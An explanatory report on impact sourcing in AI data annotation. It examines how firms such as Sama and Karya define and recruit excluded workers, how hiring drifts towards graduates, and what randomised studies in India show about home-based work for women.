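# Impact Sourcing in Data Annotation: Hiring Excluded Workers, and What Training and Local Expertise Achieve

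## What impact sourcing is and how annotation work is organised

Data annotation means adding labels, outlines, transcripts or ratings to data so that developers can train or test an AI system on it. AI companies buy most of this work from outside suppliers. Impact sourcing means buying from suppliers that deliberately hire and develop people with poor prospects of formal employment, including slum dwellers, villagers, refugees and people with disabilities. The practice grew out of data entry and similar office work in the 2000s and moved into annotation as demand for AI training data rose. Its supporters say that it improves workers' lives and helps them get better jobs, and that buyers get labels at least as good as those from other suppliers.

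### From the client's instructions to the delivered file

Suppose a company that makes driver-assistance software has several thousand street photographs and needs an outline around every pedestrian. The company, known as the client, must first write down what counts as a pedestrian, which is harder than it sounds. For *CityPersons* (2017), a public set of street images, annotators also had to search each picture for statues, mannequins, and people on posters or reflected in windows, and mark them as areas to ignore. For *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018), annotators had to draw boxes accurate to within two pixels. Each box had to cover the whole body, so they had to estimate where any hidden parts ended.

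The annotation company then assembles a team, and a team leader briefs it. Before work began on *KITTI-360* (2021), another street dataset, annotators did pilot tasks until they had shown they could do the job, and a few of the most reliable later checked the others' work. For *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan interviewed 25 annotators in India, along with managers and clients in several countries. They found that training for a new project usually took a few days, but companies in a hurry sometimes skipped it and had newcomers learn by sitting beside a colleague. The team leader also sets a daily target. One common method is to give sample images to a strong, an average and a weak annotator and average what they finish.

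Each morning the team leader hands out the day's images. The annotator first corrects any work returned from the day before, then starts on the new images, drawing each outline and choosing its class and attributes. The time this takes depends heavily on the method. In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016), drawing and checking precise outlines of everything in one street photograph took more than an hour and a half on average, while a coarse version took under seven minutes. The KITTI-360 annotators labelled scenes in three dimensions, about 240 frames at a time, which brought the time down to 45 seconds an image.

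A quality analyst collects the files before the day ends. In the companies that Wang and colleagues studied, there was one analyst for every four or five annotators, and the analyst checked every label. A senior analyst then rechecked a random sample, and the project manager made a last check before delivery. By then accuracy was around 98%, though some companies pushed for zero errors. The supplier does all of these checks itself, so a careful client checks the work again. *MESSI* (2025), which presents a set of city images taken from several heights, reports that a planned check of only a share of the subcontractor's work grew to cover nearly all of it.

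The client also decides what is correct. One of the Indian annotators described a client returning a delivery because the team had not separated dry grass from gravel at the roadside, a distinction missing from the original instructions. Staff at the two impact-sourcing firms observed for *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) defined quality in nearly the same words, as doing what the client expects.

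A small firm goes through the same steps with fewer people. One of those two firms, a European company whose workers were refugees and migrants from the Middle East, outlined car damage in photographs for a Spanish client. The client supplied the software and a PDF with step-by-step instructions. The firm's founder dealt with the client and did the final check. An experienced annotator, who did not know what the client wanted the pictures for, picked the team, translated the briefing into Arabic, answered questions over a chat channel and reviewed the pictures daily. Five others drew the outlines from home, and when their outlines began to differ, he called them into the office for a few hours.

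### Three ways to buy the work

The client in the pedestrian example could have used a crowd platform, a website that gives annotation tasks to self-employed people, usually for a fee per task. Amazon Mechanical Turk is the best-known example. *The Nexus of Microwork and Impact Sourcing* (Meyers, Minic and colleagues, 2017) describes the tasks as small, often taking seconds or minutes. The platform matches workers with tasks and leaves most of the other work to the client, including writing the tasks, weeding out bad answers and dealing with the workers. Some of the clients whom Wang and colleagues interviewed paid more for an annotation company because they had hired their engineers to build AI systems and did not want them managing a crowd. Platforms are still widely used, and *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) describes much of their workforce as low-paid or unpaid.

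A conventional firm employs managed staff and does not set out to hire disadvantaged people. In practice, it often selects against them. All 25 of the Indian annotators had a degree in engineering or technology, and nearly half had found their job through a friend, classmate or fellow graduate. Managers described similar hiring in Nepal, Kenya and the Philippines. One manager said that requiring a degree was a quick way to screen for English, computer skills and some understanding of what the labels are for. Many companies also set a programming test, although none of the 25 had ever needed to write code at work. The supplier for *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate computers, still looked for a bachelor's degree or higher, even in its "non-technical" pool. It found 56% of its annotators in India and 24% in Nigeria. Staff at conventional firms generally get a salary, a work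 laptop and some benefits, on contracts that in India lasted 12 to 18 months on average.

An impact-sourcing firm sells the same service to the same clients as other annotation firms and runs much the same checks, but chooses some or all of its workers because they are disadvantaged. Samasource, the non-profit that later became the company Sama, took referrals in Kenya from community groups, schools and charities. It scored applicants on a survey about their circumstances, then gave them a written test and an interview, according to *Samasource*, a profile by the Solutions for Youth Employment (S4YE) coalition. This process replaces the degree requirement with an assessment of need and a lower skill requirement.

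A buyer can infer little about the employment contract from the label "impact sourcing". Of the two firms in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, one employed about 200 people in Buenos Aires, mostly young residents of slums and very poor neighbourhoods, on steady salaries with benefits. The other, in Europe, had three salaried employees and around 60 freelancers, whom it paid by the picture, much as a crowd platform would.

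### Two definitions that count different people

The usual starting point is the Rockefeller Foundation's *Job Creation Through Building the Field of Impact Sourcing* (2011), which the consultancy Monitor Group prepared. It defines impact sourcing as employing "people at the base of the pyramid, with limited opportunity ..." as the principal workers in outsourcing centres. The base of the pyramid meant anyone living on less than $3,000 a year in local purchasing power. The report gives a looser definition a few pages later, covering any outsourcing that brings formal jobs or supplementary income to people in low-income areas with few alternatives. This second definition has no income threshold and would include occasional piecework.

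Leila Janah, who founded Samasource, defined impact sourcing more narrowly. In her 2017 book *Give Work*, quoted in *The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023), she reserved the term for giving work to "the poorest of the poor", meaning women and young people in rural areas, slums or other places of high unemployment.

The definitions differ on college graduates in Indian villages that have no office jobs. The Rockefeller Foundation counted them, and reported that most impact-sourcing suppliers in rural India hired such graduates. They live in the right kind of place for Janah's definition, but they are hardly among the poorest of the poor. Samasource would have struggled to meet its founder's definition at that date. In the foundation's profile, 70% of its workers were university graduates, and most of those in Kenya came from the urban middle or lower middle class.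 Another of the foundation's five case studies was txteagle, which sent small paid tasks to mobile phones. It estimated that 80% of its workers were urban, and most were middle class.

Janah's wording is looser than the foundation's main definition in that it requires only "work opportunities" and does not mention a formal job. Anyone judging a programme therefore has to consider both whom it hires and what kind of work it offers them. Wang and colleagues' version, written for annotation, describes companies that offer jobs to people historically excluded from formal employment and that prioritise worker training and local expertise. In this sense, an excluded worker is someone kept out of formal work by poverty, place, sex, disability, displacement or a similar barrier.

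The foundation also sorted suppliers into five models by how work reached them. Under the direct model, a firm sells to clients and does the work in its own offices, called delivery centres. Under the next three, a firm runs centres through local partners, takes subcontracts from a larger outsourcing company, or gets orders from an intermediary that finds clients for many small suppliers. Under the fifth, micro distribution, a firm sends tasks straight to individuals' phones and computers, as txteagle did. The foundation rated the direct model best for quality control and easiest for tracking what happened to workers, but it also needed the most investment.

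### From data entry to AI training data

Janah first imagined a for-profit marketplace for outsourced work, but in 2008 she set up Samasource as a non-profit. By early 2011 it was a San Francisco intermediary that won orders from American and British clients, split them into small tasks and passed them to 16 suppliers in five countries. S4YE lists three grants to Samasource for its work in Kenya under the Rockefeller Foundation's programmes: $67,900 in 2009, $799,200 in 2010 and $750,000 in 2014.

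A 2011 Rockefeller Foundation paper estimated that impact sourcing provided about 144,000 direct jobs worldwide and projected 780,000 by 2015. In 2013 the foundation launched Digital Jobs Africa, a $100 million initiative that at first focused on call centres and data entry. In 2017, Meyers and colleagues found that impact sourcing organisations were struggling to grow and cover their costs. Several donors had moved their money to less controversial programmes for young people.

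Annotation became a new product for the firms, which had previously offered image tagging alongside transcription and digitising records. By the later 2010s, according to S4YE, Samasource's projects included annotating images and building datasets for machine learning, though it still sold transcription. By then running its own delivery centres, the firm became a for-profit company in 2019, with the old non-profit as a shareholder, and later shortened its name to Sama. Muldoon and colleagues put its East African workforce at between 2,000 and 4,000 in 2023. Sama announced 1,108 job cuts in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026) reported that the company was liquidating by November 2026.

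Sama sought workers in Kenya and Uganda who had lived in poverty or had never held a formal job. Digital Divide Data is older and started in Phnom Penh in 2001. At the time of a Rockefeller Foundation profile, it hired poor young people in Cambodia, Laos and Kenya, about a tenth of them with physical disabilities, and gave them scholarships to study while they worked. iMerit built its workforce in India around young people from low-income families, and CloudFactory began by training young people in Nepal before expanding to Kenya. Humans in the Loop set out to find annotation work for refugees and others affected by conflict. Karya, which grew out of a Microsoft Research project, set out to pay rural Indians for recording and labelling speech in their own languages.

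### Four claims to test separately

Firms tend to present impact sourcing as a single good thing. It rests on four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. The firm reaches excluded people. Samasource reported that 76% of its new recruits in 2016 had little or no income. That is also true of many students and recent graduates, so a judge needs to know about schooling, family circumstances and earlier work as well.

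2. Training makes these people able to do the job. This claim can pull against the first. One early Samasource cohort included people who had left primary school, spoke no English and had never seen a computer, and 80% of the cohort failed. Samasource began screening applicants more closely and results improved, at least partly because it was now training different people.

3. The job improves their lives and prospects. S4YE gives a rise in income from under $2 a day to $8. Some of those recruits would have found other work in the meantime, so the more telling number is the gap between them and similar people who never got an offer. Prospects need a later measurement, after the worker has left.

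4. The data is at least as good as other suppliers' data. A delivered accuracy of 98% after three rounds of checking may owe more to the checkers than to the annotators. A fair test sends the same items to different kinds of supplier under the same instructions. For *Quality Assured* (2024), a study of image annotation, the researchers declined to answer annotation companies' questions about the content of the instructions, so that none gained an advantage. To test this claim, some of the suppliers would have to be impact-sourcing firms, and the comparison would have to include what the client spent on checking and rework.

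## Deciding who counts as excluded and checking it

An application form does not show whether someone is excluded from formal work, so a firm has to rely on proxies, which are facts that are easy to ask about and usually accompany poor job prospects. According to Muldoon and colleagues, Sama used four: past earnings, past employment, educational opportunities, and neighbourhood or social standing.

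### Turning exclusion into a hiring rule

Each proxy admits some people who are not excluded and rejects some who are. A new graduate with no earnings, for example, may live with salaried parents. Public job programmes therefore often look at the whole family. SC Works' *Data Validation Element Low Income Status at Program Entry* (2026), guidance for a job-training scheme in South Carolina, includes a family income test with documents as proof, and states that being out of work does not automatically make a person low-income. Daproim, a Kenyan impact-sourcing firm that employs many poor university students, tried to judge family means by questioning applicants. Meyers and colleagues found that it asked where they lived, how much money their parents gave them, whether they had trouble paying school fees and what kind of energy they used.

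Whether an applicant counts as out of work depends on how far back the recruiter looks. Samasource's recruiters used a scorecard that covered education, neighbourhood and work in the past six months. A student who graduated in the spring would count as excluded on the last measure because they had been studying. An address is easier to check than an income, but it can mislead, since landlords and shopkeepers also live in slums and a maid may live in her employer's suburb.

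The firm must also set thresholds and decide how to combine the answers. S4YE reports that in the 2010s Samasource looked for people who earned less than a living wage in the informal economy, which it put at $8 a day. Its later figures used a poverty line of $1.90 a day. Someone earning $5 a day would have qualified under the first threshold but not the second. Samasource combined the answers into a single "impact score". Under this kind of score, an address in a poor area can offset a good education. A rule that required applicants to meet all four criteria would be much stricter.

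Some schemes vary the rule by place. The consultancy Avasant, whose 2012 categories Meyers and colleagues reproduce, counted university graduates in rural India but only people with a high-school education or less in Indian cities. In rural Kenya it counted those who had not finished high school. GIIN's *Performance Measurement for Impact Employment*, a catalogue of metrics from a network of impact investors, leaves the definition to each organisation. One example is a firm that defines its disadvantaged group as all its employees in a certain region of India. When firms set their own definitions, two suppliers can both report 80% "impact" staff but have hired quite different people.

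### The lapsed industry standard

The Global Impact Sourcing Coalition tried to settle who counts as excluded with a common standard. BSR, a non-profit that advises companies on sustainability, ran the coalition, and its *GISC Members* listed Samasource, CloudFactory and Digital Divide Data alongside Microsoft and several large outsourcing companies. The coalition's Impact Sourcing Standard had five sections, with minimum requirements and voluntary best practices for suppliers. It was meant to give the long-term unemployed and people living under the national poverty line an equal chance of being hired and promoted.

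The category was wide because either condition was enough. A middle-class applicant who had been out of work for long enough would qualify, as would a street trader who worked seventy hours a week and was still poor. Who qualifies therefore depends heavily on how "long-term" unemployment is defined. SC Works' *State Instruction 20 15 Participant Eligibility for WIOA Title I Programs* gives one American definition, 27 weeks or more.

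The coalition relied almost entirely on membership fees, ran out of money and disbanded at the end of 2020, as its former director explains in *Reflections on a Sunset* (Enright, 2021). BSR has left the coalition's tools online but no longer monitors or updates them, and it has stopped offering impact sourcing services. A supplier can still say it follows the Standard, but a buyer would have to check this without the coalition's help. The trade body behind GSA's *Founding Member of FormIGA* agreed its own definition in 2021, "long-term and meaningful employment to disadvantaged individuals", which has no income threshold.

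A buyer who wants a scheme with some outside checking could look at B Lab, which certifies companies as B Corps. Under B Lab's *Understanding Impact Business Models*, workers must have "verifiable chronic barriers" to employment in the region where the company operates, and companies that merely happen to employ such people don't qualify. Meyers and colleagues interviewed one client who was pleased to be working with an impact-sourcing firm in the Philippines, but they found that the firm made no particular effort to hire disadvantaged people. B Lab's criteria would have helped this client. B Lab's examples of evidence include regional employment data, job advertisements, hiring policies and agreements with partner organisations. These documents can show that a company has a real programme, but they are weak evidence that any particular worker was poor.

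### Sama's intake figures

Sama's figures for its Nairobi office are among the most detailed from any annotation company. In the first quarter of 2023, it reported that, before joining, 70% of its impact hires had lived on less than $1.90 a day and 76% had been unemployed or underemployed. It also reported that 59% came from informal settlements or low-income neighbourhoods and 30% had faced barriers to higher education.

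Muldoon and colleagues take these figures as a sign of commitment to hiring marginalised people, and they probably are. But the figures cover "impact sourcing hires", who may not be everyone the office hired, and they do not show how far the groups overlap. If 70% were poor and 59% came from poor areas, anywhere from 29% to 59% could have met both conditions. Once the 76% who lacked work are included, the share who met all three could be as low as 5%. A firm that holds the individual answers can work out the true overlap in minutes, and a buyer should ask for it.

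The figures came from staff records and a baseline survey of new entrants. Under Samasource's earlier system, workers filled in this survey online within their first two weeks. They then had to complete another every six months, and could not work until they did. This requirement gets an answer from nearly everyone, but also encourages people to click through quickly.

It is harder to ensure that workers answer honestly. Samasource applicants had already filled in a screening survey by themselves, and their answers helped decide whether they got in. Anyone who guessed its purpose had a reason to understate the family's income and to repeat the same answers after being hired. People also tend to look for a job when things are going badly, so a survey on entry will reach some of them when they are unusually badly off. "Underemployed" can also describe both someone with two hours' work a week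 and someone whose full-time job doesn't use their degree. Samasource staff told Meyers and colleagues that 90% of its workers had been unemployed or underemployed, while S4YE gives 70% for new recruits in 2016. The two figures may describe different groups, but a gap of 20 percentage points is a good reason to ask how the firm worded the question.

### How selection drifts towards graduates

Sama instructed managers in its guidelines to hire people with less schooling, but almost everyone Muldoon and colleagues interviewed at its centre in Gulu, in northern Uganda, had a bachelor's degree. A supervisor said the firm used to require Senior 4, roughly the exams that British pupils take at 16, but now hired only graduates as annotators. One manager explained that graduates grasped the concepts faster. Another, at Gulu, had noticed the change over the past year and thought it made sense, "because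 right now it's a business entity".

Managers have clear reasons to hire graduates. Graduates need less training and reach the client's accuracy target sooner, and the manager is responsible for both. There was also no shortage of them. Senior managers said that at any given time Sama might have 40,000 applicants, plus 2,000 people who had finished its introductory course. Most importantly, hiring graduates need not change the intake figures. A jobless graduate from a poor district meets the criteria for earnings, employment and neighbourhood, and at most fails the one for education. The firm could replace every school-leaver with such a graduate and still report the same poverty rate.

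Drift can also come from rules that look reasonable. After most of an early cohort failed, Samasource added an English test, and S4YE later recommended that advanced programmes screen for basic computer skills. Daproim looked for fast learners among its low-income students. Some selection of this kind is unavoidable, since annotators must be able to read the instructions. A degree requirement is harder to defend, because it screens for schooling that the work mostly does not use.

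The evidence from Gulu is good but not conclusive. Of the 46 people in the researchers' sample, 30 had a bachelor's or master's degree. This share can't be generalized to Sama's workforce, because the sample included team leaders and senior managers, and the company invited the workers and arranged most of the interviews. The researchers also spoke to current and former workers they had found independently. The managers' statements are stronger evidence than the number of graduates in the sample, since the managers had little to gain by admitting that they departed from the guidelines.

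An auditor could settle the question by using the firm's application records to compare eligible applicants who were hired with those who were not. Suppose that 1,000 applicants meet the poverty criteria and 300 of them are graduates. If the firm hires 100 people, 80 of them graduates, it has hired 27% of the eligible graduates and 3% of the other eligible applicants. Repeating this calculation for each centre and quarter would show when and where the change began. If the advertisements never mention a degree, the auditor should look at the entrance test, which may favour graduates just as a degree requirement would.

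The auditor should also pick workers at random from the payroll, check their answers against school records or a home visit, and talk to some applicants the firm rejected. Demanding payslips would be a mistake, because people who have only worked informally will not have any. The auditor should also ask who can override the process, since a scorecard does not stop managers from bypassing it. Workers at Sama told Muldoon and colleagues that some managers offered to get female applicants past the assessment in return for sex.

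### Graduates, refugees and prisoners

Gulu also shows why unemployed graduates are hard to classify. It has about 200,000 people, and Sama was one of its largest formal employers. A graduate there might have had no other chance of an office job without moving to the capital. People Matters, a magazine for HR managers, reports an estimate of two million unemployed graduates in India and an argument for broadening the definition of who counts. But a degree makes it easier to move away or wait for a better job, and each place given to a graduate leaves one fewer for school-leavers. It seems fair to count graduates from poor families who have been out of work for a long time, provided that the firm reports them separately, because otherwise they will gradually fill the programme.

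Sama's proxies would count against a refugee who used to be an engineer, because she once had a good salary, a formal job and a university education, even though all of that may be worthless where she lives now. Her barrier may be legal. Problems with work permits and payment arrangements held up a pilot that Samasource tried to set up with refugees in Lebanon. B Lab's approach suits her better because it is based on what keeps a group out of work in the region where the company operates. The case against counting her as excluded is strongest where she may legally work and employers recognise her qualifications, since annotation could then keep her from a better job. A firm that hires only the engineers among the refugees has the same problem as the centre in Gulu.

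Prisoners are the most disputed case. In 2019, inmates at prisons in Helsinki and Turku used ten workstations to label text for Vainu, a company building a database of businesses (Fortune, 2019). A typical task was to decide whether an article was about Apple the company or the fruit. Metroc, which sells data on construction projects, later made a similar arrangement, which Euronews (2024) says aims to build digital skills and reduce reoffending.

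There is a decent argument for including prisoners. A criminal record makes it hard to find work almost anywhere, and B Lab lists it as a barrier. In 2019 the coalition admitted Televerde, an American sales and marketing company that employed 425 women in prisons in Arizona and Indiana. Televerde (2019) reports a reoffending rate below 5.5% for women who have worked there, against national averages of 50% to 70%. But a company that chooses its workers will tend to pick women who were already less likely to reoffend, so the job may explain only part of that gap.

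The objections are mostly about the work itself. Inmates labelling text for Metroc earned €1.54 an hour, according to *Long hours and low wages* (Taylor, 2023). Finnish officials reply that other prison jobs pay the same and that inmates pay no rent. But prisoners cannot leave for a better employer, and Metroc needed Finnish readers, who would cost far more to hire outside prison. Experts quoted in The Verge's *Inmates in Finland are training AI as part of prison labor* doubted that the task offered much job training. Prisoners are clearly excluded from formal work, but it is much less clear that labelling text in prison helps them enter it. A firm could reasonably count former prisoners it hires on release as excluded workers and list work done in prison separately.

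### Why a count of hires is not a measure of impact

Even a firm that hired only excluded workers would not know from that alone how much the jobs had helped them. A senior Sama employee told Muldoon and colleagues that the firm only had to count the people it gave work to, because their backgrounds made each job an impact in itself. The coalition also relied largely on counting hires. BSR's *Our Challenge to Businesses* set a target of 100,000 new "impact workers" by 2020, and Enright reports that suppliers hired just over 29,000. She also says that the coalition would have needed to invest in in-depth measurement to go further.

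Some of these people would have found work anyway, so counting hires overstates a programme's effect. Suppose a firm hires 100 graduates, 70 of whom would otherwise have found a similar job within the year. Only 30 of them have a job because of the programme. If the firm hires 100 school-leavers instead, and 30 of them would have found similar work, the programme has made the difference for 70. Both programmes would report 100 hires, and the first would probably have an easier time with its clients. These numbers are invented, but in a randomised trial of Sama's programme, people who got neither training nor a job from it still had earnings.

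Counting hires also rewards turnover. A firm that fills the same job with a new person every year can report three impact workers after three years, while a firm that keeps one person reports one. Adding relatives inflates the total further. By early 2023, Sama said it had "impacted" 65,343 people, of whom only 15,083 had worked for it. Most of the others were workers' dependents, about 2.7 for each worker. Business Fights Poverty's *Galvanizing Businesses to Generate Positive Social Impact Through Impact Sourcing* uses five or six family members per worker, which would roughly double the number of dependents counted without adding any jobs.

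## Fitting the work to rural, home-based and disabled workers

Someone who meets every hiring criterion may still be unable to take the job because the office is hours away, her husband doesn't want her to leave the house, or she can't see the screen. An impact-sourcing firm can arrange the work in four main ways, which remove different barriers and have different drawbacks.

| Arrangement | Barrier it removes | Barrier it leaves | Supervision | Security | Equipment |
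|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City delivery centre | Employers who won't hire the person | Distance, childcare, family objections | Team leader in the room | Firm controls the computers and who enters | Shared computers, good power and internet |
| Small-town or village centre | Distance and the cost of moving | Childcare, family objections | Same, but experienced team leaders are harder to find | Same, repeated at every site | Same, plus back-up power and internet |
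| Phone work at home | Distance, childcare, many family objections | Literacy, access to a phone, a quiet place | Checks on finished work only | Firm can't see who holds the phone | A cheap phone, often the worker's own |
| Adapted workplace | Unsuitable building, software or routine | Travel, unless the work is also at home | Team leader who understands the adaptations | Same as for any office | Screen readers, special keyboards, quiet rooms |

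Some governments have backed village annotation centres as a response to rural unemployment. Wang and colleagues mention dozens of government-endorsed anti-poverty programmes in China, in which companies such as Alibaba and JD helped bring labelling jobs to remote areas. They also point out that an annotation company needs much less capital to start than a crowd platform, which makes a small local centre feasible. But a nearby office helps only people kept away by distance, and two experiments in India suggest that distance is a minor part of the problem for many married women.

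### Phone work in a village with no signal

The Microsoft project behind Karya aimed to give people in poor and marginalised communities extra income from digital work, according to Microsoft Research India's *Digital Labor*. *Exploring Crowdsourced Work in Low-Resource Settings* (Chopra, Medhi Thies and colleagues, 2019) describes a first test of whether they could do the work. The researchers built an Android app that showed people in rural India pictures of handwritten Hindi or Marathi words and asked them to type what they saw. Most of these people were new to digital devices and read mainly in local languages. A follow-up paper, *Crowdsourcing Speech Data for Low-Resource Languages from Low-Income Workers* (Abraham, Goel and colleagues, 2020), reports that the villagers were more accurate than traditional digitisation firms at a similar cost. Some researchers worked on both papers, so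 this is the developers' own account.

The follow-up study collected speech. Workers read sentences aloud from a screen, so each recording already had a transcript. The researchers gave the same 3,000 Marathi sentences to three groups of 12 people. One group lived in Amale, a tribal village in western India, and another lived in a slum in the small city of Kolhapur. The third group was engineering students in Mumbai, who are typical of the people who do this work in India.

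The village of Amale had no mobile signal, and none of the participants had a smartphone. The researchers lent each of them a phone that cost less than $50 and earphones with a microphone, showed them a short video, watched them for an hour and then left for two weeks. The recording app stored the recordings on the phone until the researchers returned. It had three main buttons with hand-drawn pictures, for recording, listening and moving on, and it played each recording back automatically. Younger villagers showed older ones how to use it. As people got quicker, they sometimes moved on without listening properly, so the researchers added a back button for later studies.

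All 36 people finished, producing 109 hours of speech, or about three hours each, though reading, replaying and repeating must have taken much longer. Abraham and colleagues judged the recordings from the two poor groups to be comparable in quality to the students'. Each person earned 3,000 rupees (about $45), slightly more than the 2,814 rupees that two weeks of full days would have paid at the minimum wage. The payment was 11% of annual income for a family at the researchers' poverty line of 27,000 rupees a year.

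This is encouraging, but the participants were volunteers who could already read Marathi. The Amale group averaged ten years of schooling, and some had degrees. A local non-profit had worked in each of the two poor communities for years, and a company would have to find or pay for a similar introduction. The phone also cost about as much as the worker earned, so lending phones only makes sense if the firm can reuse them. Reading aloud also suits a cheap phone unusually well. Drawing boxes accurate to two pixels, as the annotators for the EuroCity street images had to, would be much harder on one.

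### Which jobs women took in West Bengal

People who can do phone work may not take it up. Ho, Jalota and Karandikar (2025), in *Bringing Work Home*, used Karya's app to study take-up in and around Kolkata, India. They recruited women from 1,670 households. The women could read Hindi or Bengali, had access to an Android phone and were outside the labour force. Recruiters did not mention a job until after the first survey, so the sample includes women who had no interest in one. Nearly all were married, 69% had never worked for pay, and only 36% said they had the final say over whether they worked.

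The researchers picked 1,250 of the women at random and offered each a month of part-time work, while the others got no offer. Every offer covered the same tasks, up to 4,000 short recordings at up to one rupee each. Most involved reading out a phone command, such as a request to set an alarm. Harder ones involved reading a sentence backwards or finding a particular sentence in a paragraph. A woman who completed everything correctly would earn about $50, around a third of her household's average monthly income.

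The offers differed in where the woman would work, whether she could choose her hours and whether she could have her children beside her. Women on fixed hours could open the app only during the chosen three-hour slot. If a woman had agreed to work without her children, checkers listened for children's voices in her recordings and withheld payment for any that contained them.

| Job offered | Share of women who started |
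|---|---|
| Office, without children | 15% |
| Home, fixed hours, without children | 29% |
| Home, free choice of hours, without children | 29% |
| Home, fixed hours, children allowed | 46% |
| Home, free choice of hours, children allowed | 48% |

Letting women work from home doubled take-up, and letting them mind their children while they worked added another 16 to 19 percentage points. Letting them choose their hours made no significant difference, so a home-based programme could set fixed hours, which make it easier to have a team leader on call to answer questions.

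The offices were about as convenient as an employer could make them. Each recruitment area had one within a walk or a short ride, the researchers refunded fares, and all the managers and co-workers were women. Even so, 85% of the women offered an office job did not start, nor did more than half of those offered the easiest job. Starting also shows only that a woman was willing to try the job, and is little evidence that she would stick at it for a year. The results held when the researchers required a woman to complete 10, 50 or 100 tasks, but even 100 tasks is only 2.5% of the month's work.

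A parallel experiment in Mumbai helps separate childcare from family objections. Ho and Jalota offered data-labelling jobs to 3,200 married women who were outside the labour force. This time the office allowed children, admitted only women and was a five-minute walk away. Only 27% took the job when it was at the office, compared with 56% when it was at home. Wages high enough to double the household's income raised take-up by just 8 percentage points. In a further test, requiring women who worked from home to check in at the office for two minutes each day reduced take-up by a quarter. Women from more traditional households accounted for most of the fall.

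Two minutes a day is not much of a practical burden, so the best explanation is that many families did not want the woman to be seen going out to work. A firm that asks home workers to come in daily to sign a register or charge a phone could lose many of the people it set out to reach. The European firm that called its refugee annotators into the office when their outlines began to differ might have struggled to do this in Mumbai.

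Families can object to home work too. Varanasi, Siddarth and colleagues (2022) found in *Feeling Proud, Feeling Embarrassed* that low-income Indian women on a crowd platform had serious difficulty getting permission from relatives. In West Bengal, most of the women who did not have the final say over working said that their husbands did. The researchers there gave women a day or two to discuss the offer at home, and a recruiter who wants an answer on the spot will probably get more refusals. Asking women in advance what they would accept is not enough either. In a related study, also in West Bengal, Ho and her co-authors found that women outside the labour force predicted poorly whether they would take a future job. Their predictions improved once they had received a real offer and had to decide.

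### From home work to an office job

Critics of home-based work worry that it keeps women at home. To test this, the West Bengal researchers returned two to three months after the final survey and made a second random job offer, again for a month. Some jobs used the app, and others involved sewing masks or making jewellery or bags.

Among women who had received no offer the first time, 19% started an office job when later offered one. The share was 8 percentage points higher among those who had first been offered a more flexible job. This is an intention-to-treat effect, which counts the many women who turned down the earlier offer, so the effect on those who actually did the home job is probably larger. Across all types of second job, the effect was 5 or 6 points, depending on the method, and was barely statistically significant. It was concentrated among women who had never worked before.

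The researchers' preferred explanation is a change in attitudes. After a job offer, women who had held more traditional views about gender roles became slightly less traditional, by about 0.11 standard deviations. The offers had no significant effect on women's say in household decisions or their psychological wellbeing. Another possibility is that the women and their families had come to trust this employer. If so, a charity could not provide the home job and then pass women on to an unfamiliar company, because the same firm would have to offer both jobs.

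The experiment doesn't settle the main worry, because the home jobs ended after a month, and a woman who could have kept hers indefinitely would have had less reason to try an office. Ho and colleagues suggest that the first job may need to be temporary, but long enough for the family to get used to it. The office jobs also lasted a month, paid piece rates and were created by the researchers. Karya says on its website that the trial found a threefold increase in women's take-up of "formal jobs" when work was flexible and home-based. Take-up of the first offer did rise threefold, from 15% to 48%, but the jobs had neither salaries nor permanent contracts.

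### What home working costs in speed and accuracy

Comparing home workers with office workers is usually misleading, because different people choose each. To avoid this problem, the West Bengal researchers waited until women had accepted the office job, then told a randomly chosen half that they could work from home instead, at any hours and with their children beside them. All of these women had been willing to come in, so any difference between the two halves came from the arrangement.

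The women took about 20% longer over each task at home than in the office and were 4% less accurate. For simple sentences they took 13% longer, with no significant drop in accuracy, but for harder tasks they took 22% longer and were 12% less accurate. The comparison probably rests on quite a small number of women, since so few accepted the office job, but the results fit other studies of home working in India and the United States.

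Interruptions seem to be the main reason. The researchers counted a work session as over when ten minutes passed between tasks, and sessions at home were much shorter. Women were slower and made more mistakes at the start of a session, so someone who keeps stopping spends more of her time warming up. A firm could send the hard tasks to the office and the easy ones home, or release work in blocks that fit into a quiet hour at home.

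The women who would only work from home were not significantly slower or less accurate than the others when both groups worked at home. A firm that advertises home work will reach many more people, and on this evidence they will be about as good as those it could already hire. *Bringing Work Home* (Ho, Jalota and Karandikar, 2024), the earlier version of the paper, also reported that among women who had accepted the office job, the share who never turned up was 25 percentage points lower if they had received the surprise offer of home work.

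Under piece rates, workers bear the loss from slower work, and their hourly earnings fall by about a sixth if each task takes 20% longer. The firm saves the rent and the supervisor's salary, though it still has to catch the extra errors. If the firm pays by the hour, it bears the loss, and above a certain volume of work an office becomes cheaper. Ho and colleagues note that a firm could also offset the loss by paying home workers less, because the wage had so little effect on women's decisions. This would probably work, but an impact-sourcing firm that did it would be profiting from the lack of alternatives it claims to remedy.

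Security is a bigger obstacle for many clients. In West Bengal, 73% of the women had their own phone, so more than a quarter shared the device that held their work. Speech tasks are fairly safe, because the sentences aren't secret and a checker can hear whether a woman is speaking. With medical scans or images of unreleased products, a relative could see the files or do the labelling, and the firm might never know. Home-based programmes will therefore find it easier to win work on public or low-risk data than on a client's confidential images.

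### What Karya's growth figures mean for a worker

Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025) reports 134,565 workers by January 2026, up from just over 50,000 a year earlier, and 58% of them were women. By July 2026, Karya had signed up more than 200,000 people and paid them $4.42 million since it began, or about $22 each. Some may never have completed a task, in which case the active workers earned more on average. An earlier article in TIME reported nearly $800,000 for some 30,000 people, or about $27 each, so the average per person has not risen as Karya has grown.

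Karya's workers earn small sums partly by design. According to TIME, Karya told new workers that the job was not permanent and that they had to make way for someone else once they had earned $1,500. The limit has evidently changed or has exceptions, since one woman on Karya's website has earned $2,762. A cap spreads the work among more people but limits how much each can earn.

Karya reports that workers' annual income rose by an average of 25.8% in the 2025–26 financial year. Workers reported their starting incomes in a survey, and there is no comparison group. Karya also says that 72% of its workers had no income of their own beforehand. A percentage rise from zero is undefined, so the calculation must either leave these people out or use something else, such as household income. A funder should ask which it does, and what the median payment is in rupees.

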